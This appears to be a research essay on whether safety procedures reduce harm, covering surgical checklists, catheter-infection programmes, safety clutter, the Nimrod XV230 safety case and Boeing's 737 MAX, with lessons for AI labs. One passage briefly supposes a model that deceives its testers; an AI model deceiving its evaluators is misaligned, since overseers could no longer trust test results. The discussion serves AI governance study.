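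Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, dispute both the definition of a high-reliability organisation and the cases. Roberts had proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass, and that landing on aircraft carriers has a relatively high accident rate. Choosing organisations for their good records also leaves out those that had disasters, which may have had strict procedures and respected their experts too.

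The favourable cases were also unusually easy to manage. Their staff understood the technology almost completely, and the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather with little consequence. The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for its roughly 4,000 most critical components, and NASA was under constant pressure to launch. An AI lab is more like the shuttle programme, because its researchers do not fully understand their models and it may lose customers if it delays.

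## Do checklists and management systems reduce harm?

Hospitals offer a fairer test of formal process than organisations chosen for their good records, because they count deaths and infections in similar ways and researchers know when each one adopted a procedure. Harm fell by a third or more after hospitals adopted some procedures, while others had no measurable effect.

### The surgical checklist

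In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms who the patient is and where to cut, checks that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and counts the sponges. Everyone gives their name and role.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight volunteer hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*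 (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) was a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario | Norway, where teams used the whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 7,688 patients | About 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals | 4,475 operations |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after | 19.9% without, 11.5% with |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after | 1.6% without, 1.0% with |
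| Larger than chance would explain? | Both | Neither | Complications only |

The pilot had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during the same months would be credited to the checklist. Haynes and colleagues reply that the study took less than a year, and that American hospitals showed no similar improvement around that time. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The results at one hospital in a rich country are harder to explain. For 94% of patients, staff there already carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, or the cause may have had nothing to do with the checklist. The researchers could not measure how often teams held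 the briefings.

### Why a pilot and a mandate can differ

Complications fell at all eight pilot hospitals, including Toronto General in Ontario. Because an Ontario hospital improved when it used the checklist, the province's disappointing result needs another explanation.

The pilot hospitals received much more than a checklist. Each had a local project leader, support from management, training, and a report on its own weak points. They started in one to four operating rooms. A hospital required to adopt a checklist can do so without any of this, and it may report full use even when staff treat the checklist as a formality. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, observers found that use was incomplete there too and varied between surgical specialties.

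Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was less than half the pilot's. Even in the pilot, deaths at the hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario study's margin of error rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the pilot, but it is consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth.

Scotland had more success with a national programme. Deaths after surgery there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to a systematic review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, compared with 0.003 points a year before, and patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement. However, the checklist was only one part of a broader safety programme, so other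 parts may explain some of the decline. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that results were mixed overall.

### The Norwegian trial

Haugen and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, but in random order. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. The specialties still waiting served as a comparison, which helps separate the checklist's effect from a general trend.

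Five groups is a small number to randomise. The mix of operations also changed. Orthopaedics rose from a third of the total to more than half, while the share of heart and chest surgery, which has far more complications, fell slightly. Adjusting for the mix of operations and for other differences between patients hardly changed the result.

Teams used the whole checklist in only 73% of the operations where they were supposed to. The complication rate was 12.4% across all operations after the start date, which implies a rate of about 15% where teams skipped some or all of the checklist. That is higher than the 11.5% with full use but lower than the 19.9% before the start date. Teams may have skipped items more often in difficult cases, so the difference between 15% and 11.5% does not prove that full use reduced complications. Complications also fell where teams did not complete the checklist,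 which suggests that part of the overall fall came from something other than completing it.

The researchers also surveyed staff about safety culture and did not find the improvement they had expected, although teams felt better able to handle complex situations. Complications therefore fell without a detectable change in culture, which suggests that a procedure can help before people's attitudes have changed. Reason, who expected culture to grow out of shared practices, could reply that ten months was too short for that to happen.

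### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care units often give drugs through a tube in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) studied 103 units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections. Staff washed their hands, used full sterile coverings, cleaned the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoided inserting tubes in the groin where possible, and removed tubes that patients no longer needed. They kept the supplies together on a cart and worked from a checklist. If someone skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

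Before the programme, units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 days that patients spent with a catheter. After 16 to 18 months, the average was 1.4. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. The study had no control group, 48 units supplied no baseline figures, and nobody checked how faithfully staff followed the five practices. The units also introduced other safety measures at about the same time.

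In 2009 England launched its own version, Matching Michigan, in more than 200 units. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60%, ending close to Michigan's final rate. But the units joined in four stages, and those still waiting to join improved as quickly as those already taking part. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. Most or all of the improvement might therefore have happened without the programme. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports a 50% fall in 18 months during Spain's programme in 192 units, but the English results give reason to question how much of that fall the programme caused.

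Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the Matching Michigan programme. Of those 17, one transformed its practices and culture, five stepped up work they had already begun, and 11 changed little.

Some of the reasons lay in how the two programmes were run. A university and the state hospital association led the Michigan project. Its units met every six months at workshops that the participants gradually took over, and infection specialists from outside each unit counted the infections. A government agency led the English programme. Each group attended two training events, and units decided for themselves how to count infections. One senior doctor complained that the programme "was dumped on top of us from above".

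Dixon-Woods and colleagues also describe a theory of why the Michigan programme succeeded. In this theory, units wanted to keep up with their peers, belonged to a close network, and came to see infections as a problem they could solve together. Regular data showed which units were lagging, and the organisers mostly persuaded people, though they sometimes threatened sanctions. Researchers developed this theory after the event, so it is plausible but untested. The evidence that the programme worked is stronger, because a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using it improved faster than the general trend.

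England's experience suggests that safety procedures may not need local ownership to work. The government had promoted almost the same practices since 2007, in a campaign that many staff considered harsh and coercive, and infections fell during those years. If that campaign contributed, then people can resent a procedure and still follow it well enough to prevent harm. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that hospitals can reach good practice by many routes.

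### Better practice without better outcomes

The largest of the checklist trials gave the most discouraging result. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) studied 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh and 157,689 women who gave birth there. They randomly assigned one facility in each matched pair to the BetterBirth programme, which combined a childbirth checklist with eight months of coaching. Coaches visited each site about 42 times but supplied no clinical training, money or equipment apart from paper copies of the checklist.

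| | Two months after the start | Twelve months after, four months after coaching ended |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended practices carried out, coached sites | 73% | 62% |
| Recommended practices carried out, other sites | 42% | 44% |
| Births where coached sites used the checklist on admission | 57% | 17% |
| Births where coached sites promptly gave the drug that reduces bleeding | 80% | 54% |

Staff at the coached sites clearly changed what they did, but 15.1% of births there ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother, against 15.3% at the other sites. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 17%, so a modest benefit is possible, but the results give no evidence of one.

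Semrau and colleagues maintain that the practices are sound, because each is backed by its own evidence, and suggest that staff's use of them did not improve enough. Proper hand hygiene reached only 35%. Staff measured mothers' blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures when the pressure is dangerously high. Skills, medicines and care at referral hospitals may also have been too poor for a checklist to make up for.

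A later analysis of births from the same trial, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, seems to support them. The odds that a baby died were 18% lower for each additional practice staff carried out. However, births were not randomly assigned to receive more of the practices, and staff dealing with a baby in trouble may have had less time for routine steps. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that more frequent coaching led staff to follow more of the practices but did not improve health. This makes it less likely that slightly better compliance would have saved many lives.

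Formal process may not outlast the people who first cared about it. In Uttar Pradesh, a local staff member was supposed to keep the paper checklist in use after the coaches left, but within four months most births went ahead without it. SUBSAFE has lasted for decades, but the Navy pays for audits and yearly training to keep it going.

### Certificates and inspections

Many companies go beyond single checklists and run a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking the controls. An outside firm can certify that the system meets a standard such as OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. The certificate shows that the company has the required processes, but the standard does not set a maximum injury rate, so a certified company could still be dangerous.

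Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether American workplaces with a safety management certificate were safer. The working paper behind the study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined private records from large certification companies with government injury data. The researchers found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries fell further after they were certified. BSI, which sells such certificates, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified sites and says the research "was able to conclusively prove" the benefits. That claim is too strong because certification is voluntary, and managers who have just decided to take safety seriously may apply for a certificate while making other improvements that could also reduce injuries.

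Results elsewhere are less favourable. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse records. Robson and colleagues (2007) systematically reviewed research on safety management systems and found mostly favourable results, but judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

The evidence for government inspections is better, because California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

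This effect is smaller than the one reported in the checklist pilots, but it is more believable because the inspected firms had not volunteered. The result still comes from one state and concerns ordinary workplace injuries, and we can't tell from it whether the inspector's findings, the threat of a fine or the attention itself made the difference. Inspectors can examine the machines and the people using them, whereas a certificate mainly attests to a company's processes.

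### Why some procedures worked

Following a checklist faithfully seems to matter, but a hospital can apparently neglect much of it and still benefit if it does the few things that prevent the most harm. In the surgical pilot, only 57% of patients received all six tracked steps even after the checklist was introduced. At the hospital where complications fell by three-quarters, no patient did, because staff there never recorded a proper check of the airway. But they had started giving antibiotics on time, and earlier studies had found that this alone cuts wound infections by 33% to 88%. In Uttar Pradesh, staff followed many more of the recommended practices, but perhaps not enough of the ones that mattered most.

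The successful programmes also addressed hazards that people already understood. Doctors knew how bacteria enter the blood and which disinfectant kills them. The difficulty was getting busy people to do the right thing every time, and a checklist suits that problem. The same hazard came up with every patient, so staff had constant practice. Michigan's units could also tell from their monthly infection numbers whether the effort was working.

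Some mistakes in AI development are familiar and can occur many times a year. A lab may forget to repeat its safety tests after a late change to a model, or leave an employee with access to systems she no longer needs. A checklist, with someone entitled to stop the work, could plausibly reduce these mistakes. The evidence from medicine applies fairly directly here, at least if managers back the procedure and somebody counts the mistakes.

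It applies much less to dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a new model that deceives its testers in an unfamiliar way. Labs have no proven precaution against these dangers comparable to chlorhexidine. A lab can require staff to run a test before each release, but it usually has no record of past accidents showing that models which pass the test do less harm. Staff might then comply fully without reducing harm, and the lab could not easily tell.

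A lab also could not evaluate its release procedure the way hospitals evaluated theirs. At one major model every 110 days, it would need more than 2,000 years to release as many models as there were patients in the surgical pilot. But it could run a proper trial on smaller, more frequent decisions. It could introduce a new review one team at a time, in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did, and then compare how many planted errors reviewers caught in the teams that had started and in those still waiting.

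## When does safety process become box-ticking?

On many industrial sites, workers fill in a card before each job to record any hazards they see. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), the Australian safety researcher David Provan describes a mine whose managers believed their cards were working because people filled them in. Provan and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the worker went back to ticking the boxes and did the job anyway because it needed doing.

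The cards at this mine did not get the machine fixed, even when a worker used them properly. An auditor who counted cards would still have approved, because compliance was almost perfect.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, granted that bureaucracy had reduced harm and made safety more consistent and transparent. But he argued that each new measure was bringing less benefit, and that companies had begun to manipulate their injury figures. According to *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), Dekker held that rules and paperwork take up much of the working day and shift attention from hazards to compliance. He blamed the bureaucracy on legislation, liability and insurance, the use of contractors, and technology that makes it easy to monitor people and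 store records. Most of these affect a company more as it grows.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, try to explain why managers don't notice the problem. They distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. It is very hard to show that a precaution prevented an injury, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead, such as completed forms and training records. Rae and Provan regard safety work as mainly a performance, but not a pointless one, because a company that stopped doing it could not convince outsiders that it was taking enough care and might be unable to operate.

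*Safety work versus the safety of work* also divides safety work into four kinds, listed in *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post critical of the paper. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, and administrative safety work sets and follows rules. Physical safety work changes the workplace itself. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals spent their effort mostly on the first three and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. The professionals struggled to bring about physical changes, partly because line managers' objectives took priority over safety advice.

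At an AI lab, the closest thing to physical safety work is changing a model or restricting who can use it. If a lab hired many safety staff who wrote policies and answered customers' questionnaires but seldom changed a model, the size of its safety staff would be a poor measure of its safety.

### How safety clutter builds up

In 2018 Rae, Provan, Dekker and a colleague introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. They described three ways it forms.

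The first is duplication, in which two activities do the same job. Australian builders write "safe work method statements", which set out the hazards of a task and how to control them. In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), an employers' representative said that some of these statements had grown to 60 to 90 pages and nobody read them. Firms therefore added a short risk card that covered the same hazards, but kept the long document.

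Generalization means applying a rule to work that does not need it. Provan describes companies that required permits for dangerous jobs and then began requiring them for every job. Workers had to complete five or ten times as many permits, so they became very quick at it and no longer treated the dangerous jobs any differently.

Over-specification means adding more detail than a task requires. Provan gives an example on The Safety of Work, a podcast he hosts with Rae. He recalls a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product that any supermarket sold.

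Each of these additions probably seemed reasonable to whoever made it. Clutter accumulates because adding a procedure is easier than removing one. Every accident, audit and safety meeting is an occasion to add something, but there are few occasions to remove anything. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organisations in the 2018 research demanded evidence before adding an activity. But anyone who proposes removing one has to show that it does no good, and colleagues may suspect them of not caring about safety.

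Provan describes a company whose drivers had to list their route and planned breaks on a form, which a manager then signed. The company later installed equipment that let an operations centre follow every vehicle around the clock, but drivers still had to complete the form. When Provan asked why, staff eventually agreed that they probably no longer needed the form.

Fear of legal trouble also keeps old procedures in place. When Provan asks people what stops them from removing a procedure they know to be ineffective, about two-thirds mention legal liability and a third worry about removing something that keeps workers safe. Union representatives told Lim and colleagues that employers use paperwork to shift blame, since a company can point to a procedure the worker failed to follow after an accident. If so, companies may benefit from documents that do nothing for workers.

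Clients and outside auditors add to the workload. One contractor in the same study had nine audits in 20 days. Another kept rewriting its safety system because the four or five external auditors it dealt with each year disagreed about what the system should contain. A contractor's representative reported spending perhaps 70% of some weeks on administration and only 30% on site. An AI lab that sells to banks, hospitals and governments in many countries could easily end up in the same position.

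The 2018 paper is mainly theory, with examples from organisations its authors had studied. It did not measure how common clutter is, or compare accident rates at sites with more and less of it. Since then, Lim and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne have interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. Raheemy and colleagues held three sessions of about seven hours each with 29 construction safety professionals, and one team member spent about 200 hours on 11 sites in the United States.

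People in every group could describe clutter, so it is hard to dismiss as a complaint of lazy workers or stingy employers. But the researchers asked participants what made an activity clutter or seem unnecessary, so they were likely to hear about waste. Raheemy and colleagues accept that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries.

### Why audits can miss the gap

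In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the departments and procedures society expects of them, even those that do not help with the work, because doing so earns trust and support. When these conflict with the practical demands of the job, people keep the formal structure for show and work in their own way. This gap between structure and practice is called decoupling, and managers help to maintain it by not inspecting the work too closely and by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

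Meyer and Rowan, who were not writing about safety, thought that decoupling formal rules from daily work could help an organisation keep its outside supporters while its staff got on with the job. In a hazardous business, though, decoupling means that regulators and directors may be relying on precautions that nobody takes.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave reasons to doubt that outside audits would expose this. Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they often check its internal controls and records. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to check. In some, a specialist department deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before, which is decoupling again. In others, the audit changes the work itself, because people concentrate on whatever auditors can verify. A lab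 where this happened might favour safety tests that yield a clear score over an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

Power describes a tendency, and some audits do examine the work itself. Most SUBSAFE auditors do the same kind of job at other sites, so they are better placed to notice a gap than an outsider with a list of required documents.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

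The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which was supposed to identify such dangers. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared this one between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Haddon-Cave Review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

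BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's project team the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

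In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the base that operated the Nimrods had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. He thought safety cases like this one had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

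He found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked the process used to produce the document, but seldom whether its argument was right. Witnesses at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described similar problems. One former railway inspector complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

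Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He knew in hindsight which hazard mattered, but his conclusion is plausible because the hazard was already on the list. The evidence also suggests that the Nimrod needed stricter process in at least one respect. A rule against signing the safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remained open might have saved the aircraft, if someone had enforced it.

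So he recommended keeping safety cases but making them short. He wanted the military to write them itself, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The ministry kept safety cases, and the UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on how to write them, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. Keeping safety cases may well be sensible, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits.

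A lab's report on a new model could fail in similar ways. Its writers might assume the model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster, or managers might approve the report with serious questions still open. Readers could check for some of this by asking who wrote the report, whether the people who trained the model contributed, and what happened to each unresolved risk.

### Objections to the critique

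Much of the evidence for clutter is opinion. Provan asked about 150 safety staff at one organisation to rate how far some 25 safety activities reduced risk, and more than half of the activities were rated neutral. He takes this to mean that many staff do not believe in what they are doing, but it might equally mean that they do not know whether the activities reduce risk. Workers are good judges of whether a form suits the job, but they may be unable to tell whether it has ever prevented an accident.

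Provan describes a case in which he nearly got this wrong. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea told him their risk cards were useless because head office required them to be in English, which the workers did not speak. When he and the managers looked into it, they found supervisors sitting down with ten or twelve workers before each job, asking what each of them thought and writing the answers on the cards. He says it was the best conversation of its kind he had seen in 20 years. In his opinion, these conversations explained the mine's good injury record.

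Some procedures are also meant for rare events. A smoke alarm isn't clutter just because it stays silent for years, and if hazards were rare, finding two in 8,000 cards wouldn't prove that the cards were useless. The stronger evidence against the cards is that a worker reported a broken machine twice and then did the job with the machine still broken. This suggests that whether a bad answer changes what people do next is a better test for box-ticking than how often a procedure finds something. A lab could check what followed its last few worrying test results.

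There is a case for making procedures harder to remove than to add. An unnecessary form wastes some time every day, whereas removing a necessary one could contribute to a disaster years later. In Rasmussen's model, other safeguards can hide the loss until then. But unnecessary procedures can also reduce safety if they take attention away from serious hazards.

Managers can also use efficiency as a reason to cut safety itself. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod review, describes how the Ministry of Defence's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, through programmes called "leaning" and "streamlining". Over this period the ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF, lost its flight safety inspectorate and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. In 1998 a team from that inspectorate warned of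 the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave also used the word "dilution" to describe the decline of the ministry's safety culture, but he traced it to budget cuts and constant reorganisation, with no growth in staff. The ministry was paying for a long and useless safety case while removing the people and audits that might have exposed the document's faults. An organisation can therefore have both too much safety paperwork and too little oversight, and a general campaign against bureaucracy may well cut the oversight instead of the paperwork.

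### What happens when organisations remove clutter

Provan reports on experiments that removed burdensome procedures from some groups of workers and kept them for others. He says the groups without the procedures took more safety precautions during the job, followed the remaining rules more closely and communicated better. He suggests that people who fill in a form before a job tend to think they have already dealt with safety. But he gave no figures in his talk, and the outcomes he listed were behaviours, not injuries. He also runs a consultancy in this field.

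He also cites Queensland Urban Utilities, a water company that replaced its written risk assessment with a conversation. At many companies, he says, an apprentice fills in the form in the truck while the others set up the job and sign it afterwards. The Queensland company trained its staff to hold the discussion that the form was supposed to prompt, and involved the regulator in the change. This kind of removal is less risky because it keeps the procedure's purpose and changes only how people carry it out. But the company lost the written record, which could matter more for an AI lab, because later reviewers may need to know what people thought about a model before they released it.

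Independent evidence is scarce. In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), the safety psychologist Dominic Cooper reviewed the school of thought that includes Dekker's work and found no published, peer-reviewed evidence showing whether any of its ideas work in practice. The RMIT team wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested the consequences of removing supposed clutter, and that companies might remove something protective by mistake. The first point seems to overlook the trials that Provan described, but it is hard to give those trials much weight without published results.

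The RMIT team has not yet tried removing any clutter. Its leader, Helen Lingard, writes in *What is safety clutter, really?* that construction companies are reluctant to remove even procedures they suspect are clutter. She doubts that a company can solve the problem alone, because many requirements come from clients, auditors and regulators. The team plans to map how clutter develops and then seek agreement across the industry on what to remove.

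Raheemy and colleagues separate pure clutter, which has little value however well people do it, from conditional clutter, which would be useful if it were shorter, more relevant or easier to use. Outdated policies are pure clutter. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a report from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, gives another example, which is treating a company's overall injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injuries. Three of the four families of clutter the researchers identified are conditional, which suggests that redesigning a procedure will often be a better first step than abolishing it.

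## How did Boeing's safety culture fail despite its procedures?

Boeing had written design requirements, hazard assessments, a system for tracking problems found in test flights, and employees whose job was to represent the regulator. It still sold the 737 MAX with a fatal flaw. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

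The common account begins in 1997, when Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, became Boeing's president, and later said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from most of its airliner engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes current and former employees who said that cost and schedule had slowly displaced engineering judgement. It also cites the economist William Lazonick, who found that Boeing spent $17.4 billion on dividends and $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. The total is about six times one analyst's estimate of what a completely new aircraft would have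 cost.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The employees approached the committee after the crashes, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. The spending shows what managers valued, but not that they cut a particular safety test to pay for it. Boeing was a very large company long before 1997, so it did not simply outgrow its founders' supervision. If the merger weakened safety norms, it probably did so by changing who led the company and what they rewarded.

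### Airbus, larger engines and MCAS

Competition is another explanation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he saw little business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that a new small aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had committed to new engines for the 737, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

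The 737 is a 1960s design that sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise when it was already high, which could cause a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. The pilots' controls also felt too slack in one manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires for certification. Boeing's solution was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

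Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, but that crew, unlike the next one, had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit and told them which switches to turn off.

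Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Competition from Airbus put Boeing in a hurry, but that alone does not explain why the MAX lacked these protections.

### The wish to avoid new training

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA mandated that training, which could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

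The goal affected specific decisions. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That June, employees discussing MCAS noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system.

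Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But separate groups within the FAA each received only some of the details. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a document the FAA uses to work through unusual features, if they had fully understood MCAS. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically about MCAS.

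In March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot knew.

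An AI lab's product team would face a similar temptation if it could decide alone which releases count as minor updates.

### Why the safeguards did not stop the design

Boeing's engineers expected pilots to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. The company's hazard assessment did not rate the failure as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, and no rule required the company to do so.

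| Safeguard | Its purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements for MCAS | Stop the software from interfering with recovery from a dive | The finished system violated them |
| Failure analysis | Find faults that could cause an accident | Boeing did not repeat it after making MCAS more powerful |
| Reports of test-flight problems | Track each problem until someone resolves it | A review in June 2016 decided that false sensor readings did not call for a redesign |
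| Chief project engineer's approval | Make a senior person responsible for important design choices | Teal did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Represent the regulator inside the company | At least four knew about the ten-second test, apparently without telling the FAA |
| FAA approval of the safety analyses | Provide an independent check | The FAA delegated the final approvals to Boeing within months of certification |

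Boeing's engineers raised concerns about MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight the following June, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which he may well have believed but was wrong. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told it probably was not, although a pilot could end up fighting the software, as happened in both crashes. A company can therefore fail even when its staff raise the right concerns and a system records them, because nobody with enough authority checks the answers.

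Teal was supposed to have that authority, but no engineers reported to him. He told investigators that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", and that he had relied on their advice. After the first flight, Boeing gave him restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. By contrast, SUBSAFE separates design approval from responsibility for the schedule.

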